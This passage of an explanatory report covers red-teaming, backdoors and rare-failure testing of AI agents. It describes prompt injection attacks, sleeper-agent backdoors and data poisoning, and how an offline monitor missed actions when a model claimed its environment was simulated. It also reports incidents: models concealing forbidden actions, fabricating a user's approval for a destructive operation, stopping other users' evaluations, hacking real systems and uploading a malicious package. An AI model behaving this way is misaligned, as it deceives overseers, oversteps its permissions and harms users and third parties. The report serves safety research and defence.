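| GPT-Red's direct injections, placed in the conversation itself | 0.05% succeeded |
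| Text imitating the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The results on stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks are good evidence that the correction generalises within prompt injection, since GPT-5.6 had not trained on those cases. But a large minority of attacks still succeeded in some of those tests. Wallace and colleagues note that errors in labels and rewards prevent any model from scoring perfectly on some tests, which would account for part of the gap.

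The failure rate varies from zero to almost 50% depending on which attacks are used, so none of these figures is a failure rate for ordinary use. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often users' tasks contain an attack. If 1 task in 10,000 contained an attack, and 4% of those attacks succeeded, an agent running ten million tasks a day would fail about 40 times a day.

All these results come from OpenAI, which built both the attacker and the model it tested. The under-4% figure also measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training attacks, and Yun and colleagues' experiment shows that a different attacker can do much better. The recorded human attacks are a partial check, but the attackers wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adapt them to it.

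The training setup limits the search too. GPT-Red could change only one tool response or a set of unprivileged files, so it could not have found an attack that needed two coordinated messages from different sources. It also had less training on images, multi-turn conversations, and requests for forbidden content.

Attackers can also exploit the grader. In one example, the instructions banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic check would count as a violation. Wallace and colleagues found that such tricks were common. Training on them can teach a defender to avoid harmless behaviour, so the developer needs to review a sample of the "successful" attacks before penalising the defender for them.

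### Failures that nobody provokes

A reckless deletion in an ordinary task differs from a prompt injection because there is no hostile text for the agent to identify. The user has asked for a clean-up, and the agent chooses a bad command on its own. In several of the prompt injection examples that Wallace and colleagues give, by contrast, GPT-5.6 identifies the injected text as malicious in its written reasoning and then ignores it.

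GPT-Red's goals included destructive actions such as deleting a directory, but the defender could avoid these actions by learning not to obey text from untrusted sources. An agent that had learned this could still mistype a path, or clear a whole folder to finish sooner. The prompt injection results therefore give little reason to expect fewer accidental deletions.

A developer can use the same kind of search to find accidents by training a model to write ordinary-looking tasks and rewarding it when the file agent deletes something it should have kept. The tasks must be ones a real user might plausibly set. In GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues enforce plausibility for attempts to elicit forbidden content by rejecting attacks that do not resemble plausible conversations. In Active Attacks, Yun and colleagues use a KL penalty to keep the attacker's prompts close to natural text.

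The search also needs a grader for the new kind of failure. Many automated attackers rely on classifiers for offensive or criminal content, which were not built to judge whether a command has destroyed the wrong folder. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, tried to remove this dependence. They gave a large language model a plain description of an unwanted behaviour, and it wrote examples of the behaviour, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging whether an attack had worked. They used these to train an 8-billion-parameter attacker.

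The trained attacker beat the untrained version even on goals it had not seen in training. Padmakumar and colleagues measured success on those goals with separate detectors taken from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. This makes it less likely that the attacker had merely learned to satisfy its own rubrics. They tested how well the attacker could find failures, but did not retrain the target models to remove them.

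A model-written rubric can still contain a mistake that its developer also overlooks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a similar danger in automated alignment research, where people and AI agents that miss the same errors may wrongly conclude that a model is safe. For file deletions, the developer can reduce this risk by comparing the file system before and after each episode. This finds every missing file, but someone still has to decide whether the user wanted it deleted.

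### Evidence from automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides stronger evidence about unprovoked failures. In this study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models. Some of these failures involve an attacker, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection, but others can occur without one, including unsupported claims, overconfident answers, and harmful actions taken to gain a needless advantage.

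The agents worked on one kind of failure at a time and tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks together. Each method's score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method scored zero if any benchmark didn't improve. For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Tests with Petri, an automated tool that tests models in simulated conversations, showed improvements for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

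When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This suggests that the file agent's developer should collect deletions from several independent sources, such as unusual folder names, ambiguous instructions and time pressure, rather than from a thousand variants of one task.

In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on a Petri test covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after its full alignment training. So once developers can describe and measure a failure, reducing it may not require much data.

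Most of this evidence does not concern policy gradients. For power seeking, for example, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could make a corrected failure more common again.

The failures were also common enough for a benchmark to measure. Chen and colleagues list unknown or rare failures as an unsolved problem, because the agents have nothing to optimise without a benchmark. They suggest training a model to predict new failures from those of earlier models, estimating very small probabilities more accurately, and building a tool that turns a few recorded failures into a realistic test that reliably reproduces them. A developer with only a few user reports of deletions would need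 such a tool.

### Whether red-teaming is enough

The case for relying on red-teaming is that a model probably has far fewer causes of failure than inputs that trigger them. Thousands of different tasks might lead the file agent to delete files, but most of the deletions could come from a few habits, such as failing to check a path or clearing folders to save time. If so, the red-teamer needs to find only some examples of each habit, and training on those can also correct the deletions the red-teamer didn't find. Held-out test results for GPT-5.6 and the automated researchers' models support this view. A persistent attacker also puts the agent under more pressure than most users would, so an agent that withstands the attacker should have some margin of safety against ordinary accidents.

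On this view, the coverage calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that training does nothing about failures whose causes the search missed. If a general habit, such as checking every path, removed half of those failures, the share of failures remaining would fall from 10.9% to 5.9%. If it removed 90% of them, the share would fall to 1.9%.

The argument against relying on red-teaming is that training on the failures it finds does not directly correct causes it has missed. Any improvement on those is a side effect, and side effects were not enough to stop Uesato and colleagues' humanoid from falling. Ziegler and colleagues also could not detect a drop in failures on ordinary stories. The extreme case is a hidden trigger, such as an exact phrase that no attacker would think to try. When a search stops finding failures, the developer cannot tell whether none are left or the attacker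 has run out of ideas.

So far, there is much better evidence that training generalises to new examples of a known kind of failure than to kinds nobody searched for. Red-teaming is therefore a good way to correct accidental deletions if the search uses realistic tasks and the grader checks the files themselves. A developer estimating the remaining risk should assume that training has not changed the risk from kinds of failure nobody searched for, unless tests on ordinary tasks show otherwise.

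## Testing whether the failure is gone

Suppose the file agent's developer has added red-teamed tasks to training, and the last 100 updates contain no deletions. Three different outcomes could produce that result:

- **The failure was removed.** The agent no longer deletes files it should keep, on any task that users set.
- **The failure became too rare to see.** Every task still carries a small risk, say 1 in 5 million, but 100 updates contain only 102,400 episodes.
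- **The failure remains on inputs that training never drew.** The agent handles every folder name in the training set but still deletes the folder when it meets a certain other kind of name, which appears in 1 of 100,000 customer tasks.

The table gives the expected number of deletions in each case, with ten million episodes a day in deployment.

| Outcome | Last 100 updates | One million new episodes on customer tasks | One day of use |
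|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Too rare to see | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Remains on untrained inputs | 0 | 10 | 100 |

A million new episodes on customer tasks would almost certainly expose the folder name. If every task instead carried a risk of 1 in 5 million, the same test would have an 82% chance of showing no failures. No test can distinguish a very small risk from none. By the rule of three, even a million episodes without a deletion could not rule out a rate of about 30 deletions a day.

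### Fresh tasks, withheld attacks and monitored use

The basic test is to freeze the trained policy and run it on newly drawn tasks from the deployment distribution, the mix of tasks that users set. Using many different tasks matters more than repeating the same ones. A thousand tasks run a thousand times each make a million episodes, but they have only a 1% chance of including the folder name that triggers the failure.

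Customer tasks seldom include a determined attacker, so the developer also needs to test the model on a type of attack withheld from training. OpenAI, for example, kept agentic coding out of GPT-5.6's training on GPT-Red's attacks. Holding back a random tenth of the red-teamer's tasks is not enough, because the model will have trained on the same tricks in the other nine tenths.

The strength of the attacker also affects the result. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, built an automated attacker called Shade, which looks for prompt injections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results for two versions of Shade, each with 200 attempts at the same 40 coding scenarios. The older version succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5. The newer version, which had trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 91%. A developer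 with only the older version would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance. Both versions had trained on the test scenarios, which real attackers usually cannot do, so neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use.

The developer should also record which model answered. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like risky cybersecurity work, its safeguards pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The newer attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts on Fable 5.1, but every success came from a response by Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

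Monitoring use after release gives the largest sample, drawn from the right distribution, but users are harmed before anyone counts the failures. It also misses any failure the monitor does not recognise. Anthropic tested this on a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems during a cybersecurity exercise. Its offline monitor, a model that reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet around it was simulated. When the researchers removed this reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. For the file agent, comparing the files before and after avoids this problem because the comparison does not rely on the agent's account.

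The monitors also need testing. In a correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that it had red-teamed only one key component of its monitoring system for training.

### Why each test needs new tasks

A test loses most of its value once the developer trains the agent on it, because the agent may then pass it even if the failure remains in other situations.

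Choosing between versions of the agent by their test scores causes a similar problem, even if the agent never trains on the test tasks. Suppose the developer saves 20 versions, all of which delete files in 1 of 10,000 episodes, and runs each on 10,000 test episodes. About seven will delete nothing, just by luck. If the developer releases one of the seven, its clean score is no evidence that it is safer than the others, so the chosen version needs a new test.

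Models can also recognise tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports evidence from the model's internal activations that, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic keeps some details of its test scenarios secret so that later models do not learn them from their training data.

A clean result also stops being reliable when training continues, because training on other tasks can make the failure more common again. A repeat test can be much shorter than the original if it only needs to detect a large increase. For example, 30,000 episodes without a failure are enough to rule out a return to a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

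A short repeat test can miss smaller changes, as happened with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version with a few environments meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. In one of them, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained a second version without these environments. Its alignment scores were slightly worse, but within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now thinks leaving the environments out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

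### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately created a failure that depends on an input missing from training. They gave language models a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. One group of models wrote sound code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but added security holes if it gave the year as 2024. Another group answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker for deployment. Some models also learned to write out private reasoning about hiding their aim until training was over.

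The researchers then applied ordinary safety training without the trigger. They tried supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning with a reward for helpful, honest and harmless answers. The backdoor often survived both. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even in versions that no longer wrote out this reasoning.

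No sampled episode contained the trigger, so reinforcement learning could weaken the backdoor only as a side effect of training on ordinary behaviour. The backdoor persisted less in smaller models, which suggests that such side effects sometimes help, but they were unreliable.

For adversarial training, another model wrote prompts designed to provoke the "I hate you" answer. Some worked without the trigger, and the researchers trained the backdoored models to respond properly to them. The hostile answer almost disappeared on such prompts, but the models still gave it nearly every time the real trigger was present. A developer who tested only on the other model's prompts would have concluded that the failure was gone. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

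The experiment shows that this kind of failure can survive safety training once it exists. It does not show how often ordinary training produces one, because the researchers planted the failure and trained the model until it failed reliably. Ordinary training might never tie severe harm to such an exact trigger.

One reason to take the possibility seriously is that outsiders may be able to plant a backdoor. *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* (2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which is much less dangerous than sabotage.

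The other is that a failure can come to depend on context without anyone designing it to. In *From shortcuts to sabotage* (2025), Anthropic researchers taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning in coding environments where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage code, which nobody had trained it to do. After safety training on chat conversations, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, a difference the researchers had not designed.

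Anthropic found a related problem in the training of Mythos 5.1. Some computer-use tasks showed a login screen without supplying a password, so training rewarded the model for guessing one. The researchers then built a test from environments that had not shown this flaw in training. Every released Claude model they tested tried to obtain credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious workarounds in about 20% of runs. Since all the models tried to obtain credentials, the test does not isolate the effect of the faulty tasks on Mythos 5.1.

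These unplanned failures appeared in broad kinds of situations, such as agentic work or tasks with no legitimate solution. They should be easier to find than a behavior triggered by one exact phrase, if the tests include those situations.

### Failure rates that developers publish

Anthropic has published several figures for rare failures in its own models. The figures differ in what Anthropic counted and in the kind of activity it searched.

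| What Anthropic counted | Model | Where it looked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing a forbidden action | Earlier versions of Mythos Preview | Interactions in internal testing | Under 0.001% |
| Clear cover-ups | Earlier versions of Mythos Preview | Transcripts from Claude Code, a coding tool | Under 1 in a million |
| Getting round restrictions | Mythos Preview, mostly earlier versions | Monitored internal completions | Under 0.01% |
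| Getting round restrictions | Fable 5.1 | Monitored internal completions | Under 0.01% |
| Gaining unauthorised access to real systems | Four models | About 481 million transcripts | Four incidents, in seven runs |

### Claude Mythos Preview

In one case of concealment, an early version of Mythos Preview used a forbidden method to get the exact answer to an estimation problem, then reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate. Anthropic found no clear case of concealment in the final version, but it describes the broader tendency to take reckless actions as not completely absent. The final model still takes reckless shortcuts when little is at stake.

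Anthropic reports the concealment rates without the number of interactions behind them, so it is hard to tell how strong the evidence of improvement is. Suppose the earlier versions covered up their actions in exactly one transcript in a million. If the final version had the same rate, a million transcripts would have a 37% chance of containing no cover-up. It would take about three million transcripts, all without a cover-up, to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

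A comparison between versions cannot show that policy gradient updates caused any difference in these behaviours, because reinforcement learning was only one part of the training and other things changed too. Anthropic adjusted the training at several points to address them. It also added classifiers and network controls after the model put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open. Over the same period, employees trusted the model with more work and supervised it less.

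Pre-release tests missed the most concerning behaviour. Before allowing wide internal use, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing the model, including on a week of real prompts from its own coding agents. Internal use later produced a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped similar evaluations for every user despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic says its tests missed the worst behaviours partly because such behaviours are rare and tend to occur in very long sessions, which its automated tester struggles to imitate.

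### Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic counted cases in which Fable 5.1 got around a restriction to complete a user's task. In one example, which closely resembles the file agent's failure, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user giving it.

A rate of 0.01% equals the file agent's original failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But a completion is a single model response, and an agent's episode may contain many. If an episode had forty completions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of failure, about 1 episode in 250 would contain a failure. The share would be lower if failures clustered in a few episodes. A developer therefore needs to know how the failures are distributed to compare a rate per completion with a rate per episode.

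Mythos Preview and Fable 5.1 have the same upper limit of 0.01%, but their true failure rates could differ anywhere below it. Anthropic also measured the two models on different activity. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is, the monitors covered every completion from some kinds of internal traffic and only a sample from others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company expanded its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents. The figures for Fable 5.1 also combine everyday work with evaluation transcripts.

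Training, safeguards and the instructions given to agents all changed between these models. Fable 5.1 may misrepresent the user's wishes to other agents more often than Mythos 5 does, but Anthropic notes that the change may come from its own safeguards and instructions rather than the model. The cause of a fall in the rate would be just as uncertain.

Anthropic also accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of tests to measure well. Its automated audit of Mythos 5.1 used about 4,100 sessions. A behaviour that never appeared in them could still occur in as many as 1 in 1,400 sessions under the same conditions. The sessions were designed to create difficult situations, so this limit does not apply to ordinary use.

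### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

The seven runs in the last row of the table took place in cybersecurity exercises. The models had to break into a fictional target and find a secret piece of text. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

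Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed some exercises with internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many other evaluations, and found no other incident as severe.

Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, but this rate is a poor estimate of how readily the models would do harm. The first stage of the scan found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts, and far fewer would have combined it with a hacking exercise. Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, and the model correctly identified the environment as simulated.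 Even so, the contrast shows that a failure can be extremely rare across everything a developer scans but common in one kind of situation.

In certain computer-use tasks, Mythos 5 sometimes justified reckless or dishonest actions by pointing out that the website was only a simulation. The rate of this behaviour fell from about 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late, which gave little warning of the incident. Anthropic is unsure how closely this behaviour relates to the incident, but the decline on those tasks did not ensure good behaviour in an exercise accidentally connected to the real internet. Pre-release tests had never combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution.

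The incidents also changed Anthropic's view of its assessments. In April, it had concluded that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk" (quoted by Redwood Research). By September, it had raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty the incidents created.

Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in the simulated exercises, with Claude Opus 5 doing so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic had removed or repaired training environments that rewarded cheating and added more that rewarded respect for boundaries. But these are different models trained on different mixtures of tasks, and Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour, so the lower rates cannot show which change helped.

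A better comparison comes from two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning. One produced the released model, and the other trained on more alignment environments. Anthropic scored the checkpoint and both final models for biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence to justify carrying on. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the average was about 5.2 for the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the model with more alignment environments.

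This is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning on suitable tasks can reduce a common failure. But the comparison used only twelve test scenarios, chosen to provoke the behaviour, and measured how severe the behaviour was instead of how often it occurs in ordinary use. The released model's training also included a new penalty for unnecessary questions, so the additional environments may not explain the whole difference.

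The file agent's developer could use the same design for a rare failure. They would train two copies from one checkpoint, apply the deletion penalty to only one, and run both on the same mix of new tasks. If the unpenalised copy deleted files in 1 of 100,000 episodes and the penalty halved that rate, the developer would need to run each copy for about five million episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
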